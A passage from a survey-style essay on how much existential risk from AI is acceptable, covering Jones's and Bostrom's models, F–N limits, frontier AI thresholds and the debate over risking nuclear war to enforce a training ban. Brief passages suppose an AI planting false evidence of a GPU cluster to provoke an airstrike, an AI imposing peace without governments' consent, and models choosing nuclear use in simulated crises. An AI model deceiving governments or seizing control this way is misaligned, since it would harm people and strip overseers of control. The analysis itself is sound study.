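Infinite wealth adds very little. In these units, a year at today's consumption is worth 6 and the ceiling is 7, and ordinary growth would move people towards the ceiling anyway. Longer lives add far more because every extra year is worth nearly the full 7. Jones says lower mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because both concern whether people are alive. With log utility there is no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. He finds this unappealing, and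 it's one reason to prefer a coefficient above 1.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. When Jones reduced the discounting so that later generations counted for much more, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged. This fits the usual view among people who care about the distant future that such concern is a reason for caution. But if AI halved the death rate, the acceptable risk rose from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

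The 91% figure assumes that people either adopt the AI now or face a 1% death rate forever. But ordinary medicine could lower the death rate over the following centuries, and people could adopt a safer AI later. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice while research is still reducing the risk, and that his calculations apply once nobody can reduce it further.

### How much to spend on safety

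*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will be developed and examines how much safety is worth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP, mostly by staying at home, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual GDP per person of $85,000.

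The amount worth spending also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. No amount of money can remove more than half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the people alive today. Adding one future generation of the same size raises the recommended spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

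Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including extinction risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Those zeros occur when a low risk is combined with ineffective spending. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main example buys about $3 worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar would buy only 30 cents' worth. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 would only just justify some spending, even if all of that risk fell within the next ten years. The case for very large budgets therefore depends on both a risk near 1% and effective research, and there is hardly any evidence on how much risk a given sum would remove.

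### Surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts years of life rather than money. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, and around 170,000 people die every day. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

If the operation succeeds, he assumes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. People who stayed at that rate would live for another 1,400 years on average. Let x be the chance that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy, compared with never launching, if:

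(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 97%

The limit is high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. It would rise to two thirds if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately, which suggests that they value the later years of a very long life less than the earlier ones. Bostrom allows for this with the same kind of curve that Jones uses for money, but with a coefficient of only 0.26, a typical value in health economics. Someone with that coefficient would refuse the coin flip, but the 97% limit falls only to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much more than 40. Jones gets low limits by capping how much people can benefit from money, while Bostrom's models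 have no similar cap on the benefit of extra years of life.

#### How long to wait

Superintelligence now or never is an unrealistic choice, since safety research could reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting has a cost, because about 2.5% of people die each year and miss the longer life. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date gives the risk p* at which people should stop waiting:

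p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. A higher r means a lower p*, because waiting reduces the risk more. The delays below, from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are for a risk that starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch | Best delay with 3% discounting |
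|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. If research is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. If the risk starts at 5% and falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

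Discounting means giving less weight to a year of life the further off it is. The centuries that people might gain are mostly far off, while the danger of dying at launch is close, so discounting at 3% a year gives less reason to hurry. At the slowest rate of progress in the table, it changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Discounting can instead favor an earlier launch if life after superintelligence is much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If that life is twice as good, the 11.3-year delay falls to 6.7 years.

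Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after people have built the AI system, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. In one of his examples, the system is five years away and the risk starts at 50%. The risk falls by 5% a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. The best pause after building the system is about 16 months in this example. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If people could also choose how quickly to build the system, they should skip the five years and go straight to the pause.

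Bostrom's models take the person-affecting view, and he leaves the impersonal view for later work. He writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. In reply to readers, he has denied that the simple model makes a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that, if its assumptions were true, launching at any lower risk would raise life expectancy, and it omits factors that his later models include, such as the lower value people may place on very distant years.

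### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend lives but still finds Bostrom's paper reckless. Bostrom is known partly for arguing that future generations matter, and Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish an analysis that ignores them and postponing one that includes them. Readers may remember the advice to hurry and forget the analysis's limits. If anyone objects, Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

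Bostrom answers that ethics is complicated, so it helps to study one part at a time. He doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and in earlier papers he isolated the impersonal view in the same way. He also argues that governments are closer to the person-affecting view in practice. Critics reply that governments plan nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years. That shows some concern for later generations, though Bostrom is surely right that governments spend far more on the living.

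This dispute matters because even a modest concern for the future can cut the model's recommended risk by two thirds. One reader suggested supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they would then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

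The models also leave out much of what living people want. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Many people want their children to outlive them, or want humanity to continue. Bostrom did consider concern for relatives, but argued that it roughly cancels out, since old people would accept a delay for their grandchildren and young people would accept an earlier launch for their grandparents. This seems reasonable for living relatives, but it doesn't cover a wish for humanity to continue.

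Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but a company or government that launched superintelligence would be making that decision for everyone. Requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, so he proposes requiring the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's own analysis strengthens this objection, because he finds that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable, so no single date would suit everyone.

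Some readers complained that the paper neglects other ways to extend life. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing in the next few decades, most people alive today could wait for a safer launch. Bostrom agrees that such a breakthrough would justify a longer delay, and he models what would happen if the death rate fell sharply. But he doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is, and by using the 40-year figure in his main models, he assumes that it won't come. He also leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Including them would lower the acceptable risk.

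Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A critic objected that the simple model therefore treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain and giving the other 3% very long lives. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about later generations should think the first is worse, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that setting out to kill people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that people may care about how unequal the result is. Both replies depend on considerations outside the model, which is a reason not to use its risk thresholds as a guide to what is permissible.

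### Adding nuclear war to the models

Jones notes that, for someone concerned only with their own survival, the death of 10% of the population is the same as a 10% chance of extinction. These models would therefore treat a nuclear war that kills 2 billion of the world's 8 billion people as equivalent to a 25% chance of extinction. Under the planner's three policies, any one person's chance of dying is 12.5% for racing, 7.75% for the enforced halt and 6.25% for the slowdown.

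Jones's 4.9% limit compares AI with a world in which nothing else threatens humanity. Suppose instead that the only alternative to racing is a permanent halt, with its 7.75% chance of death from war or extinction. The limit for racing is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0775) × 325/342 ≈ 12%

Racing has a 12.5% chance of death, which is just over the limit. If AI also halved the death rate, the limit would rise to about 35%, and racing would be well below it. The same AI is much more acceptable when the alternative is dangerous, so a government can't determine the acceptable risk of AI without also estimating the risk of the alternative. The slowdown is safer than either policy and must also be included in the comparison.

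#### War during a pause, and war because of one

Bostrom considers whether AI systems slightly weaker than AGI might raise the stakes between countries and set off a major war. If the world becomes more dangerous during a pause, the pause should be shorter. In his example, doubling the death rate has a fairly modest effect on the best delay. He also mentions that countries might fight after accusing each other of cheating on an agreement to pause.

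A war started to enforce a pause has a different effect, because it counts as a harm of pausing. Suppose the war kills a quarter of humanity at the start of the pause and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year.

| Risk from AI at the start | Life expectancy if people launch now | Life expectancy with the best pause | Chance of war that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,120 years | 1,121 years | 0.3% |
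| 50% | 700 years | 910 years | 92% |

At a starting risk of 20%, the best pause lasts eight months and gains people less than a year on average, so a 0.3% chance of war is enough to make it a bad idea. At a starting risk of 50%, the pause gains so much that it would be worthwhile even if war were more likely than not. Two people who agree on how to value lives could therefore disagree about enforcing a pause because one puts the starting risk at 20% and the other at 50%.

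On an impersonal view, the comparison is between two kinds of existential risk. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains that the risk from a danger such as nuclear war accumulates over time, whereas superintelligence may be a danger that humanity faces only once. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), people should delay launching AGI as long as another year of safety research raises the chance of success by more than a year of other dangers lowers it. If those dangers together had a 0.1% chance per year of ending humanity, and AI risk began at 50% and fell by 10% a year, they should launch after about 38 years, at a risk of just under 1%. Bostrom's person-affecting model gives a risk of 19% for the same rate of progress. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and worried that selfish decision-makers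 would have reason to accept more.

This model has the same gap as maxipok. If civilisation were sure to recover, adding 2 billion deaths to the background danger would not change the planner's launch date.

#### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

A planner who assesses AI and nuclear war separately, and prevents each one if the benefits exceed the costs, can make the wrong choice. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can happen even when the catastrophes are unrelated.

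In their model, catastrophes reduce consumption, and people can prevent one by permanently giving up a share of their consumption. Suppose there are two independent threats and people have a risk-aversion coefficient of 2. Preventing either threat alone would be worth 50% of consumption and cost 40%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test when considered separately. But once people have removed one threat, removing the other is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption and still costs 40%, so they should leave the second threat in place.

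Losses hurt more when people are already poor. When there are two threats, one catastrophe could strike people whom the other had already impoverished, so removing either threat makes the other less damaging. A government therefore has to compare preventing neither, one, or both, rather than evaluate each threat separately.

Jones suggests that his spending model could account for other existential risks by lowering the chance of surviving to enjoy the future, and that small risks would make little difference. A 27% chance of a war that kills a quarter of humanity would reduce the value of preventing an AI catastrophe by about 7%, which supports his second point. The planner's difficulty is that the enforced halt lowers the risk from AI but raises the risk of war. This makes the case for judging policies together even clearer than it is in Martin and Pindyck's work, where the threats are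 independent and a project to avert one does not worsen the other.

### Limits based on frequency and deaths

Some regulators set an acceptable level of risk directly instead of deriving it from a model of wellbeing. For chemical plants, dams and other dangerous sites, they can draw a limit on a graph of frequency against number of deaths, known as an F–N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N. The vertical axis shows F, how often per year an accident kills at least that many people. Both axes use logarithmic scales, so a limit of the following form is a straight line with a slope of −a:

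F = C / Nᵃ

The constant C sets how strict the limit is overall, and a sets how much stricter it becomes for large disasters.

In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people would be intolerable if it were more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point with a slope of −1, so an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. A Dutch guideline for hazardous sites used a slope of −2, so an accident ten times as deadly had to be a hundred times as rare. It allowed 10 deaths once in 100,000 years and 100 deaths once in 10 million years.

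A slope of −1 is neutral about accident size, in that accidents with 10 to 100 deaths and accidents with 100 to 1,000 deaths can each contribute the same expected number of deaths. A steeper slope expresses aversion to large disasters. There is good reason for this aversion, since a disaster that destroys a whole town also kills the people who would have helped the survivors. Critics answer that a death is just as bad for the victim whether or not others die too, and that a government with a steep slope may spend money on one huge risk when the same money would have saved more people elsewhere.

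The planner's choice depends on the slope. Extinction kills four times as many people as the war in the example, so it counts as four times as bad with a slope of −1 and 4², or 16, times as bad with a slope of −2. The enforced halt is better than the slowdown only if extinction is at least 5.5 times as bad as the war, which requires a slope of about −1.23 or steeper. A planner who used the Dutch slope of −2 would therefore choose the halt and accept the 27% chance of nuclear war, even without counting future generations.

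However, these lines are useless as limits at this scale. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the British line would allow human extinction about once in 800 billion years. The superforecasters' estimate for nuclear extinction alone is about 1 in 100,000 a year, which is millions of times too high. All three of the planner's policies would also exceed the limit. Regulators can't shut down the world's nuclear arsenals as they could a chemical plant that exceeds the line.

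### Thresholds for frontier AI

Nobody has years of accident records for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, so developers and governments have mostly avoided limits of this kind. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable at what probability. A capability threshold describes something an AI system must not be able to do without extra safeguards, such as giving a novice effective help with a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better founded but much harder to apply, because risk estimates are so unreliable. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions.

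The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework labels dangerous capabilities "High" or "Critical" and links each label to safeguards. It covers severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk by a much smaller event, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to write their own criteria for accepting a risk. None of the three sets a maximum acceptable probability.

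These definitions are useful for deciding which dangers need attention, but they don't distinguish between harms above the threshold. An AI system that could help someone kill 60 people and one that could cause human extinction both present a catastrophic risk under California's definition. The thresholds also cover only harm that a developer's own systems might do. A government that bombed a foreign data centre to enforce a halt could start a nuclear war without any AI system crossing a capability threshold.

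Governments have thresholds for acceptable AI risk, even if they never write them down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two rival states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state's best response is to pause once its expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds its expected gain from racing. This threshold depends on the capability gap between the two states and can differ between them, so one may want to pause at a level of risk that the other still accepts. The paper uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. A self-interested state counts only its own losses, and its threshold would be lower if it also gave weight to people in other countries.

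Each way of setting a threshold settles a moral question in advance, often without anyone discussing it.

| Threshold | Moral judgement that it builds in |
|---|---|
| Highest acceptable risk for AI-driven growth | How little extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich, and how much later generations count |
| Best launch date for people now alive | Future generations don't count, and a death matters for the years that the person loses |
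| F–N limit with a slope of −1 | Deaths count equally however many people die at once |
| F–N limit with a slope of −2 | One large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths |
| California's 50 casualties or OpenAI's thousands | Harm above the line is in one class, however large it is |
| A state's threshold for pausing | The state's own gains and losses decide the matter |

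A company or government could state these judgements by publishing three numbers for each policy: the highest chance of extinction it would accept, the highest chance it would accept of a war that killed a billion people, and how much of one risk it would trade for the other. The planner's enforced halt and negotiated slowdown differ mainly in how they trade these two risks, and none of the thresholds now in use for frontier AI covers that trade-off.

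## The dispute over risking nuclear war to prevent AI extinction

In TIME magazine in March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, ranked the danger of nuclear war against that of extinction by AI, which few people have done publicly. The dispute that followed involves most of the difficulties in the planner's choice between an enforced halt and a negotiated slowdown.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

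An open letter had just asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he had not signed it because it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, countries would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as training methods became more efficient.

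Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to state explicitly that "preventing AI extinction scenarios is considered a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk" of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

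Yudkowsky was making two claims, one about which danger matters more and one about what governments should risk. Taken strictly, the first would justify any risk of war for any reduction in the risk of extinction, much as maxipok would if humanity were sure to recover from the war. The second is more limited, but he didn't say how much risk he meant by "some".

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten uncooperative countries with nuclear weapons, which he had not written. He later clarified that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He meant that the allies should bomb the data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them in return. He thought they should announce this well in advance, because countries had stumbled into both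 world wars without knowing what their rivals would fight over.

The headline is more accurate as a description of how Yudkowsky ranks outcomes. He thinks a nuclear war with survivors would be less bad than extinction, as most people probably do. One critic pointed out that he had elsewhere seemed willing to accept nuclear devastation, not just a risk of it, to prevent AGI. But a government deciding whether to enforce a ban would be choosing between two sets of risks, and neither option would make nuclear war certain.

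Vice also objected, more convincingly, that an American airstrike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, would certainly start a war. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders described the airstrikes as ordinary treaty enforcement. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, others replied that a treaty doesn't bind countries that never signed it, and that governments have rarely used force even against countries that broke nuclear agreements. Yudkowsky accepted that attacking a country that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent, and said he did not expect governments to adopt his plan.

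His position has changed little since. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed making it illegal to own more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. They still argued that countries should bomb unregistered data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war, because they thought data centres could kill more people than nuclear weapons. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) describes a similar treaty based on MIRI's research, with sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible penalties.

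In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), Yudkowsky again argued for a global treaty to restrict AI hardware. He rejected violence by individuals, partly because stopping one company or researcher would not change where AI is heading. He began the essay with the idea that all law rests on the threat of force, but he saw an important difference between this kind of force and other violence.

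### The bargain as an inequality

An enforced ban is worth its risk of war, in terms of expected loss, if:

Δw × W < Δx × E

Here Δw is the amount by which the ban raises the probability of nuclear war, and W is the loss from the war. Δx is the amount by which the ban lowers the probability of extinction, and E is the loss from extinction. Dividing both sides by W × Δx gives:

Δw / Δx < E / W

If the war would kill 2 billion people and extinction 8 billion, each percentage point of extinction risk that the ban removes justifies up to 4 points of added war risk. Compared with the slowdown, the planner's enforced halt adds 5.5 points of war risk for each point of extinction risk it removes, so it fails the test.

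Even if a ban would remove all the danger from AI, different estimates of that danger justify very different increases in the risk of nuclear war. The superforecasters' 2022 median of 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 would justify at most 1.5 percentage points of added war risk, while the AI experts' 3% would justify up to 12.

Yudkowsky thinks extinction is almost certain if AI development continues. In the inequality, deaths from war and deaths from AI are separate losses, but people killed in a war can't also be killed by AI. If there is a 99% chance that AI will kill everyone, the expected number of survivors among today's 8 billion people is 80 million. A war that killed 2 billion people first would lower that number by only 20 million. A ban with a 1% chance of working would save an expected total of about 59 million of the people left after the war, so it would be worthwhile even if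 it made the war certain. Those killed in the war would lose the years they had left before AI killed them, but this makes little difference if the years are few.

Someone who cares only about people alive today should accept a very high risk of nuclear war if they share Yudkowsky's estimate, so his conclusion doesn't depend on an unusual moral view.

#### Where moral views make the difference

Moral views matter more when the risk from AI is lower. One writer compared people who consider only those alive today with people who also consider future generations. If the risk of advanced AI causing human extinction were between 0.001% and 10%, the writer thought the two groups would very probably disagree about fighting a nuclear war to prevent it. The writer was less sure they would disagree outside that range.

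A simple example gives nearly the same range. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 800 million people and remove all risk from AI. If only people alive today count, the war is worth fighting when the risk of extinction from AI is above 10%. If 10¹⁴ future lives also count, and we assume the survivors recover, the threshold falls to 0.0008%.

Both medians from the 2022 tournament are inside this range. Real proposals create only a risk of war, so both limits would be lower in practice. If the ban had a 10% chance of causing the war, for example, the limits would fall to 1% and 0.00008%.

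### How likely is extinction?

Yudkowsky's argument depends most on his extinction estimate, and hardly anyone else's is as high. Lawfare's review of the book separates whether companies could build superintelligence from what would happen if they did. The case that they could is fairly ordinary. Some companies openly intend to build it, AI systems could speed up AI research, and no law of physics prevents machines from being more intelligent than people. Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone.

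The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is true. But a government can act on a much weaker claim. An enforced ban might still be justified if the real chance of extinction were 30%, even though the book would then be badly overconfident.

Two commenters on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* debated what a 1% risk of ruin would justify. One put the risk at about that level and argued that Yudkowsky's proposals would then be deranged, though everyone would support them at 50%. This reader worried that a ban could delay life-extending medicine by decades and lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. The other replied that 1% of 8 billion people is 80 million, enough to justify decades of safety research. Both could be right, because safety research is less dangerous than bombing another country.

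People who know that most experts disagree with their extreme estimate have a reason to avoid drastic action, even after lowering their confidence to account for the disagreement. Otherwise, the most alarmed person in any field could impose a policy that nearly everyone else considers disastrous. The reason is weaker for someone who only recommends a policy, since governments will also hear from other experts.

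### How much would enforcement add to the risk of war?

The chance of war depends on several events. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a nuclear power builds a large data centre outside the agreement, a 50% chance that the allies then bomb it, and a 30% chance that nuclear war follows. Together, these add 3 points of war risk:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 3%

With E/W at 4, the agreement has to remove only 0.75 points of extinction risk to be worth this. But if the nuclear power does build the data centre, bombing it carries a 30% chance of nuclear war, so the allies' strike would have to remove 7.5 points of extinction risk. Destroying a single data centre might only delay one project by a year or two. It can therefore be worth threatening a strike that would not be worth carrying out, and a rival that realises this has less reason to believe the threat.

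One critic imagined the roles reversed. China's leader, convinced that AI endangers humanity, threatens to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI within six months. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply below 1%, because giving in would invite further ultimatums. It would more likely hide its data centres and speed up its research in the hope that AI could defend it. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would be no lower than before.

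A broad alliance that had announced its rules years earlier would be harder to dismiss than one country making a sudden demand. Small countries would probably comply, and the allies could try sanctions before using force. Israel's airstrikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 did not lead to all-out war, but they are poor evidence about how Russia, China or the United States would respond, because neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons.

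Governments could also bomb the wrong place. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and a GPU cluster may be easier to suspect wrongly, or to fake, than a weapons programme. An AI system trying to harm people could spread false evidence of a secret cluster inside a nuclear power to provoke the allies into attacking, which would be more likely to work the more firmly they had promised to do so.

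### Would a ban prevent extinction or only delay it?

People who doubt that a ban would last often contrast it with controls on nuclear material. Enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants that inspectors can detect. GPUs are easier to spread out, and a determined government might train AI on ordinary processors in many locations. Researchers keep finding ways to train systems with less computing power, and a ban on large clusters would encourage this work. Treaties have also failed to stop large secret programmes. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people to develop biological weapons after a 1975 treaty banned them, and Western intelligence agencies missed the programme for most of its existence.

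Supporters of a treaty can answer some of these objections. North Korea broke its promise not to build nuclear weapons, but it didn't test one until 21 years after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ordinary processors are much slower for training AI, so a secret project might need enough of them to attract attention. Supporters think a treaty could hold off superintelligence if governments adopted it today, but they accept that better training methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. Scher also acknowledges that inspectors would find it hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

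A failed ban might end in a nuclear war that only postponed the danger from AI, since most technical knowledge would probably survive. The surviving powers would be more fearful and hostile, and might rush to build AI with less care.

The example below compares a ban with no ban. It assumes that the ban has a 20% chance of causing a war that kills 2 billion people, and that there would be no war without the ban. It counts only people alive today. The ban saves lives in expectation if the risk of AI extinction without it is higher than the figure in the last column.

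| If the ban holds without a war | If the ban causes a war | Risk above which the ban is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| It removes 80% of the AI risk | Nobody ever builds dangerous AI | 6.0% |
| It removes 80% of the AI risk | AI later becomes a fifth more dangerous | 7.6% |
| It removes 20% of the AI risk | Nobody ever builds dangerous AI | 13.9% |
| It removes 20% of the AI risk | AI later becomes a fifth more dangerous | 27.8% |

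If the ban is effective, the threshold depends only slightly on what happens after the war. A weak ban more than doubles the threshold if the war would end the danger from AI, and nearly quadruples it if the war would only make AI more dangerous. Showing that a ban would be weak therefore damages Yudkowsky's case more than showing that nuclear war would not end AI research.

A further objection is that a world willing to risk nuclear war over AI would already be very different from today's. I find this harder to answer on Yudkowsky's behalf, except to say that it should be put to the planner.

 

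Governments alarmed enough to consider airstrikes could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research, impose sanctions on countries that refused to cooperate, and cut off their chip supply. These measures would lower the chance of extinction without any bombing. Airstrikes should therefore be judged by how much risk they would remove once these measures were in place, which is less than they appear to remove today.

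### AI progress as a cause of nuclear war

The inequality assumes that a ban makes war more likely, but continuing to develop AI could also lead to war. The political scientist James Fearon argued that rational governments should usually prefer a deal to a war, since war destroys things both sides could have shared. He identified three reasons they might fight anyway, and fast AI progress could strengthen each.

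- Governments may be unable to trust each other's promises. A country that gained an overwhelming lead in AI could break any agreement without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might attack before it got that far.
- Governments may know things that their rivals don't. When technology changes quickly, each side has more secrets about its own weapons and is more likely to misjudge the other's.
- Some disputes are hard to settle by dividing what is at stake. Control over a single dominant AI system might be one of them.

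Leaders under pressure could also simply make mistakes, or treat the race as a matter of national pride.

Even someone with no idea whether AI will make nuclear war more or less likely has reason to worry. If the annual risk is equally likely to rise tenfold or fall tenfold, the expected risk is about five times today's, because (10 + 0.1) / 2 = 5.05.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) gives more concrete reasons. Researchers at King's College London found that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but the article argues that no leader would hand that decision to a machine. The greater danger is that AI changes the circumstances in which people decide. China has deterred the United States with about 16% as many warheads, yet leaders may think that falling that far behind in AI would mean total defeat. Governments also can't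 measure a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around defences could cut the time for deciding how to respond from 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

An agreement that ended the race could therefore prevent some wars, and a planner should subtract these from the wars that enforcement might cause. This strengthens the case for a negotiated slowdown more than for an enforced halt, because bombing a rival's data centres would confirm its worst fears. A ban on large training runs would also do little about the missiles, which don't depend on superintelligence.

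### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want to build advanced AI sooner, because they think humanity can't live with nuclear weapons forever. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of one within a century would be 63%. Trade, prosperity and democracy seemed to be reducing the danger after the Cold War, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the return of one-man rule in China showed how quickly that progress could reverse. They argue that a superintelligent AI might find agreements that human diplomats can't, and that it wouldn't favour any one nation.

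One defender of this view also pointed out that astronomers have found no sign of alien intelligence in the galaxy. If AI often destroyed the civilisations that built it, the AIs should have survived and spread, and astronomers might have noticed them, whereas nuclear war would leave nothing to notice. But the lack of signs is just as easy to explain if intelligent life is extremely rare, in which case it is no evidence that nuclear weapons are the greater danger.

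A bigger problem is that governments would have to let the AI settle their most important disputes. AI Frontiers points out that Chinese and American leaders have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons and argues that politicians will never willingly give up such decisions. If an AI imposed peace without governments' consent, that would be close to the loss of control that people want to prevent.

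#### How long a delay is worth

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, treated this disagreement as a comparison of rates. As in Binder's model, delay reduces total risk as long as a year of safety research reduces AI risk by more than other dangers add that year.

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.001% a year. On these figures, a year's delay lowers the risk from AI by about a thousand times as much as it raises the risk from nuclear war. The strongest argument for building superintelligence sooner is that other new technologies, such as synthetic biology,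 might one day allow almost anyone to cause a catastrophe.

McAleese stresses that all of these numbers are rough, but with a difference of a factor of a thousand, they could be far off without changing the result. The comparison has two gaps that matter more to this dispute. It counts a nuclear war only if humanity never recovers, and it assumes that a delay doesn't itself make war more likely.

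The planner's figures can fill both gaps. If enforcing a delay adds 22 points of war risk, and a war has a 2% chance of being existential (roughly what the superforecasters' medians imply), the added existential risk is 0.44 points. Less than six months of safety research would offset that. The case for delay is much weaker when counting deaths among people alive today. The added war risk means 440 million more expected deaths, and each point of extinction risk removed prevents 80 million, so the delay would have to last five and a half years to be worthwhile.

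McAleese also notes that a delay could make AI more dangerous through a "hardware overhang". If chips keep improving while a ban is in force, developers could make a sudden leap as soon as it ended.

### Could safety measures make the disaster worse?

A much more general argument rests on the idea that postponing a failure can make it worse. In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne describe a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk can't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so a friend who cares about her should refuse.

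Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, not advice, and consider three kinds of reply.

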